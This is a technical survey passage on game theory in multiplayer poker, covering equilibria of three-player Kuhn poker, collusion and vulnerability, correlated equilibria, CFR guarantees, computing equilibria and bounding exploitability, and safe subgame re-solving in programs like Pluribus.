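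A strategy profile in three-player Kuhn poker consists of 48 probabilities, because each of the three players can hold any of four cards in any of four betting situations. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, fixed 21 of them by ruling out obvious mistakes, such as calling with the 1 or folding the 4. They then ran a sampling version of CFR from different random starts, looked for patterns in the results, and proved that a family of profiles are equilibria. They left open whether other equilibria exist.

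### How one player's choice moves money between the other two

In every equilibrium of this family, player 1 begins by checking. Two members of the family differ only in what player 2 does:

- In the *quiet* equilibrium, player 2 never bets after player 1 checks.
- In the *active* equilibrium, player 2 bets half the time with the 4 and a quarter of the time with the 2. Player 2 also calls more often with the 3 if player 3 bets and player 1 folds.

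The table gives each player's average winnings in ninety-sixths of a chip per hand. In the last row, player 2 departs from equilibrium by always betting with the 4 and never with the 2, while the other two players keep their strategies.

| Player 2's strategy | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet equilibrium | −2 | −2 | +4 |
| Active equilibrium | −3 | −2 | +5 |
| Always bets the 4, never the 2 | −6 | −2 | +8 |

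Player 2 earns the same in every row, so they have no financial reason to prefer any of them. But moving from the quiet equilibrium to the active one raises player 1's losses by half, and the extra money goes to player 3.

The transfer comes from the hands in which player 2 holds the 4 and hopes to win an extra chip. If player 2 checks, player 3 bluffs half the time when holding the 2. If player 2 bets, player 1 calls half the time when holding the 3. Player 3 is as likely to hold the 2 as player 1 is to hold the 3, so checking and betting are equally profitable for player 2. The choice only affects whether player 3 or player 1 loses the extra chip.

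The bets with the 2 keep player 1 willing to call. Suppose that player 2 bets, player 3 folds and player 1 holds the 3. Calling costs one chip and can win the four in the pot. Player 2 could hold the 4 in two possible deals, but the 2 in only one, because player 3 would not have folded the 4. Calling therefore breaks even when

4 · P(bet with the 2) = 2 · P(bet with the 4)

The probabilities of 1/4 and 1/2 in the active equilibrium satisfy this. The bluffs return half of the transferred money to player 1, which leaves a net transfer of 1/96 of a chip per hand.

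Two properties of two-player equilibria fail in these three profiles. Player 1 can lose either 2/96 or 3/96 of a chip in equilibrium, so the game has no single value for player 1. Player 1's equilibrium strategy also doesn't limit losses to the equilibrium amount, because player 2 can triple them without reducing player 2's own winnings. The last row is not an equilibrium, because player 1 would do better to fold the 3. But player 1 would first have to notice that player 2 had changed strategy, whereas a two-player equilibrium strategy is safe even if the player doesn't notice such a change.

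Strategies from different equilibria also do not always form an equilibrium when combined. In some equilibria of the family, player 3 bluffs half the time with the 1, and player 2 calls one time in eight with the 2 to catch these bluffs. In others, player 3 never bets with the 1. If player 2 follows an equilibrium with these calls and player 3 follows one without the bluffs, the calls never win and cost player 2 another 1/96 of a chip per hand.

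Szafron and colleagues show how to choose within the family to avoid such losses. Player 2 should bet equally often with the 1 and the 2, and player 3 should never bluff with the 1. Each then earns at least the minimum they would get in any equilibrium of the family, as long as the other players use strategies from it. Player 1 has no choice to make, because the relevant part of their strategy is the same across the family.

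In *Simplified three player Kuhn poker*, Billingham (2017) found that these free transfers are also possible in an even smaller three-player poker game when the pot is large enough. Billingham also found three distinct equilibria in a simplified version.

### Two ways to measure how far a strategy falls short

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's possible gain is the other's possible loss, so a single number can describe both. With more players, the two amounts can differ. Li and Huang note that exploitability has no standard definition in multiplayer games, and use the best-response gap, which is the most any player could gain by deviating alone.

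MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, instead measure *vulnerability*, which is how much a player could lose if the others deviate:

Vulᵢ(s) = uᵢ(s) − min uᵢ(sᵢ, s′₋ᵢ)

Here s is the strategy profile, uᵢ is player i's average winnings, and the minimum runs over all strategies s′₋ᵢ that the other players could switch to. In the quiet equilibrium of Kuhn poker, the best-response gap is zero, but player 1's vulnerability is at least 4/96 of a chip. A profile can therefore be an equilibrium even if the other players could reduce someone's average winnings by switching strategies.

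### What two players can do to a third

In three-player Kuhn poker, player 2 can shift money from player 1 to player 3 without an agreement, even by accident, because doing so costs player 2 nothing. An agreement with player 3 would give player 2 a reason to do it. In the quiet equilibrium, players 2 and 3 together win 2/96 of a chip per hand. If player 2 always bets with the 4, they win 6/96, and player 3 could pay player 2 a share of the extra winnings.

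MacQueen and Wright's game Offense-Defense shows how two players can gang up on a third without communicating. Players 1 and 2 each choose whether to attack the other or to attack player 0, who can relax or defend. A successful attack wins one chip from its victim. Player 0 loses nothing if it defends, and when players 1 and 2 attack each other, the attacks cancel out. If they do that while player 0 relaxes, everyone earns zero, and the profile is an equilibrium. If only one of them switches to attacking player 0, that player wins a chip from player 0 but loses one to the other attacker, so switching alone gains nothing. But if both switch, each wins a chip and player 0 loses two.

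An agreement matters more when the victim can adapt. Suppose three players secretly choose heads or tails, and the third pays the first two $1 to share whenever they match each other and the third player differs. If everyone chooses at random, they are in equilibrium, and the third player loses an average of $0.25 per round. If the first two both start choosing heads every time, the average loss rises to $0.50, but the third player can stop it by choosing heads too. If the first two instead share a secret coin flip before each round, they always match and the third player can't predict which side they will choose, so the average loss stays at $0.50 whatever the third player does.

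Besides sharing a coin flip, poker players who collude can tell each other their cards, avoid betting against each other, or keep raising while another player is caught between them. The equilibrium calculations in this section assume that nobody does any of this.

Players can also learn to cooperate during play. In the Lemonade Stand competition, programs from different teams played each other for 100 rounds at a time. Two players who sit on opposite sides of the ring hold the third to $6, while they average $9 each. Zinkevich and colleagues found such a pair in 67.6 percent of rounds in the first competition and 96.7 percent in the second, compared with about 23 percent under random play. A harsher attack, in which two players sit on either side of the third and leave it only $2, was rare. Some player earned less than $6 in 14.8 percent of rounds in the first competition and 1.6 percent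 in the second, compared with about 42 percent under random play.

The programs could see where everyone had been the day before, which made it easy to find a partner. Poker players see only some of each other's cards, so favours are harder to recognise and reward. This is still possible, especially when the same people play thousands of hands together.

### Correlated equilibrium

One alternative to a Nash equilibrium allows the players' choices to depend on each other. A hypothetical mediator draws a strategy profile at random from a known distribution and privately tells each player which strategy to use. The distribution is a *correlated equilibrium* if no player can gain by disobeying after hearing the recommendation. It is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if no player can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator and play a fixed strategy. The coarse version is easier to satisfy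 because a player must deviate without the mediator's information.

Self-play can find these equilibria even with many players. Ganzfried notes that CFR is guaranteed to approach a coarse correlated equilibrium in games where it may never approach a Nash equilibrium. Training doesn't need a mediator. The players' shared history correlates their choices, since on each iteration they all use their strategies from that iteration.

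The correlation disappears when each player uses their average strategy from training against opponents they did not train with. MacQueen and Wright give a two-player example that resembles a choice between two restaurants. If both players choose the first player's favourite, the first player earns 1 and the second earns 0. If both choose the second player's favourite, these payoffs are reversed. If they choose different restaurants, both lose 1.

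A mediator who flips a coin and sends both players to the same restaurant gives each an average payoff of 0.5. A player who ignored the mediator could earn at most 0, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. If the players instead flip separate coins, each still visits each restaurant half the time, but they miss each other half the time and average −0.25. Either player would do better by always going to their own favourite, which earns 0.

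A correlated equilibrium therefore lets players' strategies be correlated, although poker requires players to act independently. Players at a table have no mediator, and using a private one would amount to collusion.

### Preparing for a team of opponents

Another approach treats several players as a team against one opponent, so the game has two sides again. In a *team-maxmin* strategy, the members choose separate strategies that together guarantee the team as much as possible against a perfect opponent. In the heads-or-tails game, the first two players can guarantee themselves $0.25 per round this way. If they can share a secret coin flip, they can guarantee $0.50.

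The difference also shows how the minimax theorem fails with three players. Without a shared coin, the pair can guarantee only $0.25, but the third player has no strategy that guarantees holding the pair below $0.50, because the two might choose the same side. In a two-player zero-sum game, these two amounts would be equal.

Li and Huang distinguish games with real teams, where researchers have extended methods for solving subgames, from games among self-interested players. Six-player poker is the second kind. A player could still prepare for the worst by treating the other five as a team, but this protection can reduce the player's winnings. In the Lemonade Stand game, a player who chooses a place at random averages at least $6 against any two opponents, and no strategy guarantees a higher average. But an equal share is $8, and a player who aims only for the guarantee gives up the chance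 to earn more by pairing with an opponent.

In six-player poker, folding every hand guarantees a loss of no more than 250 mbb/game. A better defence against five colluding opponents would have to allow for them sharing cards and deliberately losing money to each other. Such a strategy would pass up many hands that are profitable against opponents who aren't colluding.

### Beating strong humans

Brown and Sandholm aimed to consistently beat people, including elite professionals. This goal avoids the problem of choosing among equilibria and is clearly testable. But we learn little from the test about how a program would do against opponents who weren't in it, and two programs that beat the same people might lose to each other. Nor can anyone compute from the rules how close a program is to the goal.

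CFR still has some mathematical guarantees with six players. Brown and Sandholm note that in any finite game, the program's average result over the training iterations approaches what the best single fixed strategy would have earned against the same opponents. CFR also learns to avoid strictly dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do, and then actions that become dominated once everyone has stopped playing the first set. These properties rule out many bad strategies, but they don't protect the final strategy against new opponents.

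### Games that nearly split into two-player contests

Pluribus's success suggests that poker is milder than the worst examples. MacQueen and Wright offer a possible reason. In some games, a player's winnings are the sum of separate contests with each of the others:

uᵢ(s) = Σⱼ uᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ)

The player has to use the same strategy sᵢ in every contest. If each contest is also constant-sum, meaning that the two players' winnings always add up to the same amount, the whole game is a *constant-sum polymatrix game*. In such a game, if the players take their average strategies from a coarse correlated equilibrium and play them independently, without the mediator, those strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

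This alone does not protect the players, because Offense-Defense is a game of this kind. A guarantee also requires each pair of players' strategies to be close to an equilibrium of the contest between them. The strategies in Offense-Defense do not meet this condition, because player 1 would attack player 0 if player 2 were not there.

Few games split exactly, so MacQueen and Wright measure how nearly these conditions hold. Let δ be the largest difference between a player's real winnings and those in the polymatrix approximation. Let γ be the most that any player could gain by deviating in one of the two-player contests. With n players, they proved that

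vulnerability ≤ (n − 1)γ + 2δ

The proof has three main steps.

1. Replace the real game with the approximation. This can change the player's winnings by up to δ before the others deviate and by up to δ afterwards, which gives the term 2δ.
2. In the approximation, each opponent can hurt the player only in their own contest. Opponents therefore gain nothing by coordinating, and the worst total loss is the sum of the worst losses in the separate contests.
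3. Each contest is constant-sum, so whatever the player loses there, the opponent gains. The opponent can't gain more than γ, so the player's losses in n − 1 contests are at most (n − 1)γ.

Poker doesn't split exactly into separate contests, because a bluff against two opponents works only if both fold. MacQueen and Wright illustrate this with a game called Bad Card, in which a player with a bad card loses one unit if either of two opponents calls and wins one if both fold. If the game split exactly, the results when both call and when both fold would add up to the same total as the two results when only one calls. Instead, the first total is 0 and the second is −2. But folding a good card is always a mistake in Bad Card, and once players stop doing it, the game splits exactly. So a game only needs to split well among the strategies that competent players use.

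### What MacQueen and Wright measured

They tested this idea in three-player Leduc poker, which has eight cards, two betting rounds, one private card per player and one public card. They ran CFR+ 900 times from different random starts and divided the resulting strategy profiles into 30 sets of 30. For each set, they searched for a polymatrix game that matched Leduc's payoffs whenever those strategies played one another, while keeping γ small.

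On average, δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004. With three players, these values bound a player's loss at about 0.026 chips per hand when the opponents switch to other strategies from the same set. The bounds were 1.9 to 3.1 times the worst losses that MacQueen and Wright found, so they are fairly tight. The profiles were also close to Nash equilibria, with best-response gaps of at most 0.013.

A tiny version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, served as a contrast. One player sees which of two hands chance has dealt and sends one of two signals. If the other two players both choose the action that matches the hand, everyone earns 1; otherwise everyone earns 0. Some runs of CFR learned to use the first signal for one hand, and some for the other. When players from different runs played together, they misunderstood each other, and the vulnerability was about 1, the largest possible. The measured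 δ was 0.5 and γ was close to zero, so the bound was also about 1. The method therefore distinguished a game in which self-play prepares players for others they did not train with from one in which it does not.

The Leduc result applies only to opponents who also learned by CFR+. Their strategies were fairly similar. The outcome probabilities for the two most different profiles in a set differed by only 21 to 26 percent, on a scale where 100 percent means no overlap. The approximation might not hold against a person who plays in an unusual way, or against two people who collude.

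### Whether the result reaches six-player hold'em

MacQueen and Wright conjecture that self-play works in hold'em because good players, whether professionals or programs, stay in a part of the game that nearly splits into stable two-player contests. They couldn't check this directly because the game is too large.

The rules of hold'em give some support to the conjecture. Good players fold most hands early, so many pots soon have only two players left. Those two then divide a fixed amount of money, and the others can't affect the result. The difficulties in this section matter most before the flop and when three or more players stay in the pot.

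Those pots may be harder to split into two-player games than Bad Card is. In hold'em, folding a fairly good hand is often correct, so even when everyone plays competently, some bluffs succeed only because both opponents fold. Even if γ and δ were as small as in Leduc, the first term of the bound would be 5γ with six players instead of 2γ with three.

The matches against people are only indirect evidence for the conjecture, because they did not measure γ or δ. In one format, 13 professionals took turns at the table with one copy of Pluribus. None of them had trained with it, so the results bear on whether strategies from self-play work against strangers. In the other format, five copies of Pluribus shared a strategy developed through self-play, which could have helped them if six-player poker depended heavily on conventions. Pluribus appears to have won in both formats, as expected if the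 conjecture is true, but something else could explain the results equally well.

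## Finding an equilibrium and checking how close a strategy is

Nobody has an efficient general method for finding a Nash equilibrium among three or more players. Nobody can even measure how far a strategy profile is from equilibrium in a game the size of six-player hold'em. Both tasks are possible in small games, where work from 2026 has made them easier.

### Why finding an equilibrium is hard in general

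Linear programming can find an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game in polynomial time. Brown and Sandholm (2019) note that nobody knows a polynomial-time method for other two-player games, and that finding one would have surprising consequences for complexity theory.

This is because the problem is *PPAD-complete*. PPAD, short for "polynomial parity arguments on directed graphs", is a class of problems in which a solution always exists but may be very hard to find. Solving one is like looking for the end of a route through a huge network of one-way streets, where every junction has at most one street leading in and at most one leading out. A driver who starts at a junction with no street leading in can never return to a junction already visited, because that junction would need an extra street leading in. The drive must therefore end, but the network may have exponentially many junctions,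 and nobody knows a shortcut that always finds the end.

Finding an equilibrium is as hard as any problem in this class, so a fast method for finding one would also give fast methods for all the others. Researchers have proved this for two players and for three or more, as Li and Huang recount in *When Are We Near Nash?* (2026). The result also holds for approximate equilibria if the permitted error must shrink as the game grows.

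Requiring the players' winnings to add up to zero makes finding an equilibrium easier only when there are two players. Adding a dummy player who makes no decisions, and whose payoff brings the total to zero, turns any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game. The original players have the same choices and payoffs as before, so the equilibria are the same. A fast method for three-player zero-sum games would therefore give a fast method for every two-player game, zero-sum or not.

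These results concern the hardest games of each size, and poker may not be one of them. They also describe how the work grows as games get larger, not how hard any single game is. Multiplayer poker might have structure that makes its equilibria easier to find. MacQueen and Wright propose, for example, that it nearly splits into two-player contests.

A game can also be too large to solve in practice even when a fast method exists in theory. Burch (2017), in *Time and Space*, points out that two-player games with hidden information are technically easy, but that very large ones can still require too much time and memory. Two-player no-limit hold'em is one of these. Six-player hold'em would be too large to solve even if it belonged to an easy class.

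### What CFR guarantees with three or more players

Part of CFR's guarantee holds for any number of players. Zinkevich and colleagues bounded each player's regret separately, so every player's average regret shrinks toward zero and the empirical distribution of the players' joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium.

But a program plays each player's average strategy rather than the joint record, and separate averages don't show how the players' choices were correlated. Li and Huang give a three-player example. Player 1 can stay out, which gives everyone 0, or go in. If player 1 goes in, players 2 and 3 simultaneously choose heads or tails, and player 1 gets 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Players 2 and 3 always get 0. Suppose training consists of two iterations.

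| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | What going in would earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration 1 | out | heads | heads | 0 |
| Iteration 2 | out | tails | tails | 0 |
| Separate averages | out | half heads, half tails | half heads, half tails | 1/2 |

No player has any regret after these two iterations, because going in would have earned nothing in either one. But if players 2 and 3 choose independently from their average strategies, they differ half the time. Player 1 could then gain 1/2 by going in, so the average strategies are not an equilibrium.

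With a single opponent, this can't happen. A fixed strategy earns the same against the opponent's average strategy as it earned on average against the opponent's strategies during training. Li and Huang use this to prove an exact formula for two players:

gainᵢ = Rᵢ + Δᵢ

Here gainᵢ is the most player i could gain by deviating from the average strategies, and Rᵢ is player i's average regret. Δᵢ is player i's average payoff per iteration during training minus player i's payoff when everyone plays the average strategies. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's Δ is the negative of the other's, so the two gains add up to R₁ + R₂, and both approach zero as the regrets do.

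If the game is not zero-sum, Δ can keep the average strategies away from equilibrium even with two players. In MacQueen and Wright's restaurant game, suppose the two players always go together during training, alternating between their favourite restaurants. Each earns 0.5 on average. Always going to their own favourite would have earned them zero, so each player's regret is −0.5. When both play their average strategies, each earns −0.25, so Δ is 0.75. Each player can therefore gain 0.25 by deviating, despite having negative regret.

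### Early three-player programs

Researchers used CFR for three-player poker years before anyone could explain why it worked. The Annual Computer Poker Competition added three-player limit hold'em in 2009, and programs that Nick Abou Risk built with CFR at the University of Alberta won by a wide margin. He and Duane Szafron published the approach in 2010. In *Regret Minimization in Games*, Gibson (2014) knew of no earlier use of CFR with more than two players.

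Gibson took over the university's three-player entries and won six of the seven events he entered between 2010 and 2013. He also proved the first guarantees for CFR outside two-player zero-sum games. One is that CFR learns to avoid strictly dominated actions, though most poker decisions are less clear than rejecting a dominated action.

Those victories were over other programs, so they don't show how close the strategies were to equilibrium. Gibson writes that CFR doesn't generally produce equilibria even in small three-player games. It came close in three-player Kuhn poker, a four-card game with a single bet, though it wasn't guaranteed to. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) cites earlier work in which CFR found a strategy profile where no player could gain more than 0.0045 chips per hand by deviating.

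### Two ways to add up the players' gains

That figure of 0.0045 is a best-response gap. To compute one, take each player in turn, hold the others' strategies fixed, and find how much the player could gain with a best response:

gainᵢ(σ) = max uᵢ(τᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ)

The maximum is over every strategy τᵢ that player i could use. The best-response gap is the largest of these gains. Researchers also use the sum of the gains, called NashConv (Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues, 2019, *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent*). Both measures are zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

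Both are easy to compute by hand in the Lemonade Stand game, where each of three players on a ring of 12 places wants to be far from the others.

| Places | Distance to nearest player | Best distance by moving alone | Gains | Best-response gap | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 10 | 2, 5, 2 | 3, 5, 3 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 3, 7 | 3, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 4 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The gap is the same in both arrangements, but NashConv is higher in the first because two players can gain by changing strategy. With six players, NashConv can be up to six times the gap. In their work on re-solving, Li and Huang use the gap because they want a limit on every player's possible gain, and NashConv can stay the same while one player's possible gain doubles.

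### Solving three-player Kuhn poker

Three-player Kuhn poker has only 601 positions, but until recently it was difficult to find an equilibrium for it with a general-purpose exact method. According to Brown and Sandholm, the best method in 2019 that was guaranteed to find an equilibrium with more than two players could handle only a handful of strategies per player. In three-player Kuhn poker, each player has 16 information sets with two actions at each, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 pure strategies.

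Ganzfried (2026), in *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, avoids listing them all by working with sequences of a player's own actions. Each player has only 33 of these, counting the empty sequence. The method turns the search for an equilibrium into a set of equations:

1. For each sequence, let x be the probability that the player's strategy assigns to it.
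2. Let r be the sequence's shortfall, which measures how much worse it is than the player's best alternative. Further unknowns, called multipliers, represent the value of reaching each decision.
3. Require x · r = 0 for every sequence, so that players use only sequences with no shortfall.
4. Find values that satisfy these conditions for all three players at once.

The full game has 249 unknowns, and it is difficult to solve because the equations multiply unknowns together. For example, player 1's winnings depend on the product of player 2's and player 3's probabilities. In a two-player zero-sum game, one can rewrite the problem without such products, so linear programming is enough.

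Ganzfried gives the equations to Gurobi, a commercial solver that replaces each product with linear bounds. The solver divides the possible values into ever smaller regions, where these bounds are more accurate, and discards regions that can't contain a solution. This works poorly if an unknown can be arbitrarily large. In an earlier version of the method, the shortfalls and the multipliers had no upper limit, and the solver failed to solve the full game in 24 hours. It succeeded only after Ganzfried removed actions that a player never needs, such as folding the highest card.

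The 2026 paper proves limits for both kinds of unknown. A shortfall can't exceed the difference between the player's best and worst possible results, which is 6 chips here. Since x · r = 0, it follows that

r ≤ 6(1 − x)

A sequence a player always uses must therefore have no shortfall. The solver can use this linear condition immediately, but it can derive one only if r has an upper limit.

With limits on the shortfalls, the multipliers or both, the solver found an equilibrium of the full game in all eight configurations, taking between 0.64 and 16.3 seconds. In each solution, no player could gain more than 10⁻¹² chips by deviating. Without any limits, the solver found no equilibrium in 300 seconds.

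Tighter limits didn't always make the solver faster. The 0.64-second run limited only the multipliers, and adding the simple limit on shortfalls increased the time to 16.3 seconds. Ganzfried ran each configuration on only one game with one random seed, so the ranking may not hold for other games or seeds.

In 2026, exact methods still could not solve versions of the game with five or six cards. That year, the same author introduced an approximate method called projected exploitability descent. It starts with any profile, changes all the players' strategies slightly in the direction that lowers NashConv, adjusts the result so the probabilities remain valid, and repeats.

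The descent method's main competitors were CFR and fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly finds a best response to the others' average strategies and adds it to their own average. In the five-card game, CFR did very well for several hundred iterations and then became much worse. Fictitious play also improved quickly but fluctuated, while the descent method improved slowly and almost without interruption. In the six-card game, both CFR and fictitious play stayed ahead of the descent method throughout.

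The best results came from a hybrid that ran fictitious play for 1,000 iterations, took the best profile found, and improved it by descent. This brought both the best-response gap and NashConv well below 10⁻⁴. The descent method needs every player's sequences in memory, which rules out even three-player Leduc poker.

### What an exact check costs

CFR's decline in the five-card game shows why one has to check a profile and not just train for longer. The check takes one pass over the whole game for each player. Each pass starts at the end of the game and works out the value of each action at each of that player's information sets, weighting the possible positions by how likely chance and the other players are to produce them. It keeps the best action and moves back to the previous decision. In a small game, the passes for all players together take about as long as one CFR iteration.

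Researchers have done this for two-player limit hold'em, which has 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points, to measure the exploitability of Cepheus. Li and Huang point out that no comparable result exists for any form of hold'em with more than two players.

Two-player no-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. A computer that processed 10¹⁸ of them per second would need over 10¹⁴² seconds for a single pass, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. The six-player game is larger and would need six passes.

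Another obstacle is that Pluribus computes most of its strategy during play and doesn't store it. Computing a best response would require its action probabilities in every situation that could arise, not just those that came up in a match. One could check the blueprint within its own abstraction, but this would miss the losses that come from merging hands and leaving out bet sizes.

### Why tests against particular opponents are not enough

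One can test a strategy by having various opponents try to beat it instead of computing a best response. The best-response gap is a maximum over all possible deviations, so it is at least as large as the profit from any deviation tested. If no tested deviation makes a profit, an untested one still might. In rock-paper-scissors, testing a player who always chooses rock against opponents who always choose rock or always choose scissors reveals no weakness, but an opponent who always chooses paper wins every time.

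Lisý and Bowling tested two-player programs against a simple exploiter, which won and so set a minimum for each program's exploitability. Two professionals each played against five copies of Pluribus, and both lost. Those matches show only that the most a player could gain by changing strategy is at least zero, which is true of every strategy profile.

A stronger test would train a program specifically to beat five fixed copies of the strategy. If the program won, its winnings would set a higher minimum for the gap, subject to statistical error. If it failed, the cause might be poor training, so showing that the gap is small requires an argument that covers every possible deviation.

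### A bound from the solver's own records

Li and Huang found such an argument in October 2026. Their method uses totals that a CFR-style solver can record as it runs, and works for any number of players. For each player,

gainᵢ ≤ R̂ᵢ + Δᵢ + Lᵢ

The first term, R̂ᵢ, is an upper limit on the player's average regret, found by summing the positive regrets at all the player's information sets. Δᵢ is the same correction as in the two-player formula. Lᵢ is the most any deviation could gain from the opponents choosing independently from their average strategies instead of jointly, as they did during training. Lᵢ also corrects for solvers that update the players one after another.

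In the heads-or-tails example, R̂₁ and Δ₁ are both zero and L₁ is 1/2, so the bound equals player 1's actual gain. From the regrets alone, the profile would have looked like an equilibrium.

A program can compute the first two terms without computing a best response. It can compute Lᵢ with one backward pass per player, or replace it with a cruder bound that needs no pass. The largest of the players' bounds is then an upper bound on the best-response gap.

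Li and Huang first tested the method in two-player Leduc poker with a rule that refunds only part of each player's bets after a tie, so the game is no longer zero-sum. They generated 64 versions with different refunds, ran 16 variants of CFR on each, and computed the bound at 128 points during every run. For each version, they chose the profile with the smallest bound.

The chosen profile had a gap of at most 10⁻⁵ in 57 of the 64 games, and the bound was small enough to prove this in all 57. Checking every recorded profile exactly would also have solved 57. On two other sets of 64 games, which Li and Huang had not used to choose the variants, the method solved 59 and 57. An earlier solver that learns part of its update rule from similar games was reported to solve 96 percent. That figure counts the best profile found by exact checks during each run, and the games were different, so the two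 results aren't directly comparable.

They also ran 12 variants on one three-player Leduc game for 65,536 iterations. The table shows four of them.

| Variant of CFR | Smallest gap during the run | Bound at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts the next regrets and discounts old ones (PDCFR+) | 1.17 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.26 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Forecasts regrets and changes its settings on a schedule (HS-PCFR+) | 2.16 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.83 × 10⁻⁶ |
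| Forecasts regrets and gives later iterations more weight (PRM+) | 5.50 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.65 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Makes no forecast and weights all iterations equally (RM+) | 1.78 × 10⁻³ | 3.83 × 10⁻³ |

The method chose the second variant because it had the smallest bound, although the first had found a profile with a smaller gap. Both did far better than the best previously published result for this game, a gap of 10⁻³. None of the variants is guaranteed to approach an equilibrium with three players, so these results are further evidence that CFR-style methods can do well in small multiplayer poker games without such a guarantee.

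The bound is not always close to the true gap. Suppose a player can stay out and get 0, or go in and then choose between −1 and 0. A player who always stays out cannot gain by changing strategy, but if they would choose −1 after going in, the bound is 1. This is because the bound includes the full regret at the second decision, even though going in and choosing 0 would earn no more than staying out. The bound was much tighter in the Leduc tests because of the strategies the solvers found.

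In these small games, the full bound didn't save any time. It took 0.19 milliseconds to compute for a two-player profile, compared with 0.15 for an exact check and 0.12 for the cruder bound. Keeping the extra records also made the solver about 28 percent slower. But the full bound shows how much of the possible gap comes from regret and how much from averaging the strategies separately.

The method also doesn't make it possible to check how close a six-player hold'em strategy is to equilibrium, because it needs a record for every possible ending of the game. Even three-player Kuhn poker has 312 endings. Pluribus sampled hands during training, merged most of them into groups, and never reached many of the betting sequences, so it lacks the complete records needed to compute such a bound.

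### What a small gap leaves open

In a two-player zero-sum game, a small gap limits how much a player can lose to any opponent, but with more players it only limits how much one player could gain by deviating while everyone else keeps to the profile. Gibson notes that even an exact equilibrium guarantees only that no player can gain by deviating alone.

The possible losses can be far larger than the gap. In the quiet equilibrium of three-player Kuhn poker, the gap is zero, but player 2 can make player 1 lose another 4/96 of a chip per hand. That is about nine times 0.0045, the largest possible gain from deviating that remained after running CFR.

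Unfamiliar partners can do even more damage. In the tiny version of Hanabi, players with opposite conventions misunderstand each other, even though each convention has a gap of zero when everyone uses it. A small gap also doesn't protect a player against colluding opponents.

For Pluribus, a gap of zero would mean that no single player could profit against five copies of the program. Against five professionals, however, only one of the six players followed Pluribus's strategy, so even an exact equilibrium would not have guaranteed that Pluribus broke even.

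## Whether re-solving can be made safe with more than two players

A gadget game makes re-solving safe between two players. In November 2026, Li and Huang's *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* proved the first comparable guarantee for several independent players. Their theorem lets a program check, once it has computed a new strategy, how much harm switching to it could do, but doesn't guarantee in advance that the strategy will be safe.

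### Where the two-player proof breaks

The two-player proof bounds the re-solving player's losses by bounding the opponent's winnings. This step fails with two opponents, because one may win more at the other's expense while the re-solving player's result stays the same.

Li and Huang therefore use a different standard, under which re-solving is safe if it does not raise the best-response gap, the most any single player could gain by deviating alone. A small three-player game shows how re-solving can raise this gap. Players 1 and 2 move simultaneously, with player 1 choosing left or right and player 2 choosing to stay or switch. Player 3 has no decisions.

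| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns | Player 3 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | stay or switch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right | stay | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| right | switch | −1 | 0 | +1 |

In the blueprint, player 1 chooses left and player 2 stays. Nobody can gain by deviating, so the gap is zero. Now player 1 re-solves. If player 2 stays, player 1 earns the same from right as from left, so the solver may return right. Player 2 then pays one unit to player 3 and could avoid paying by switching, so the gap rises from 0 to 1. If player 2 does switch, player 1 pays the unit instead.

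The usual two-player test compares the most an opponent can earn against the new strategy with that opponent's blueprint value. Both are zero for player 2, so the test misses the only player who now has a reason to deviate. It does detect player 3's gain from 0 to 1. A check for several players therefore has to count every opponent's gains, even those of an opponent who has no decisions to make.

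### Why the standard gadget misjudges what opponents believe

The CFR-D gadget deals the starting hands according to chance and the re-solving player's range. With one opponent, those probabilities are correct from the opponent's point of view, because the re-solving player's cards are the only ones the opponent can't see. With two opponents, neither can see the other's cards either, and the gadget leaves out the other opponent's range.

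Three-player Kuhn poker, which has four cards and a single bet, is enough to show the error. Suppose player 2 holds the 3, players 1 and 2 check, player 3 bets, and player 1 re-solves. In a blueprint invented for this example, player 1 checks with every card, while player 3 always bets the 4, bets the 1 a quarter of the time and never bets the 2. Player 2 should conclude that player 3 has the 4 with probability 1/(1 + 1/4), or 80 percent. The gadget does not account for player 3's range, so it uses one third.

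The payoff for stopping comes from the blueprint and reflects the correct probability of 80 percent, but the payoff for playing on is calculated in the gadget as if the probability were one third. Calling player 3's bet therefore looks far better than it is, and player 2 seems to gain by playing on even if player 1 hasn't changed anything.

Li and Huang measured this error in three-player Kuhn poker by running the gadget's calculation on a blueprint with a gap of only 0.0014 antes and leaving the strategy unchanged. For two of the opponents' hands, the calculation gave possible gains of 0.46 and 0.74. With the correct probabilities, the gains for those hands were 0.093 and 0.0026. Each opponent's total gain was less than 0.0004 when weighted by how often such hands occur.

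Adding the missing range does not solve the problem. Player 2 needs probabilities based on the ranges of players 1 and 3, while player 3 needs probabilities based on those of players 1 and 2. The gadget begins with a single random deal for everyone, so it can't use both. Li and Huang tried four ways of weighting the deals in each of ten situations, and in all 40 cases at least one opponent still appeared to gain by playing on. With three players, the option to stop no longer guarantees safety as it does with two.

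### Four ways for the gap to rise

Instead of repairing the gadget, Li and Huang's theorem limits the harm from any new strategy, however the program found it. Let σ be the blueprint profile and σ′ the same profile after one player has changed strategy inside one subgame. The theorem says that

Gap(σ′) ≤ Gap(σ) + A + Θ + Σ M_q + ε

The four added terms are:

- **A, the uncollected value.** This is the most the re-solving player could have gained by playing differently inside the subgame, with everyone else following the blueprint.
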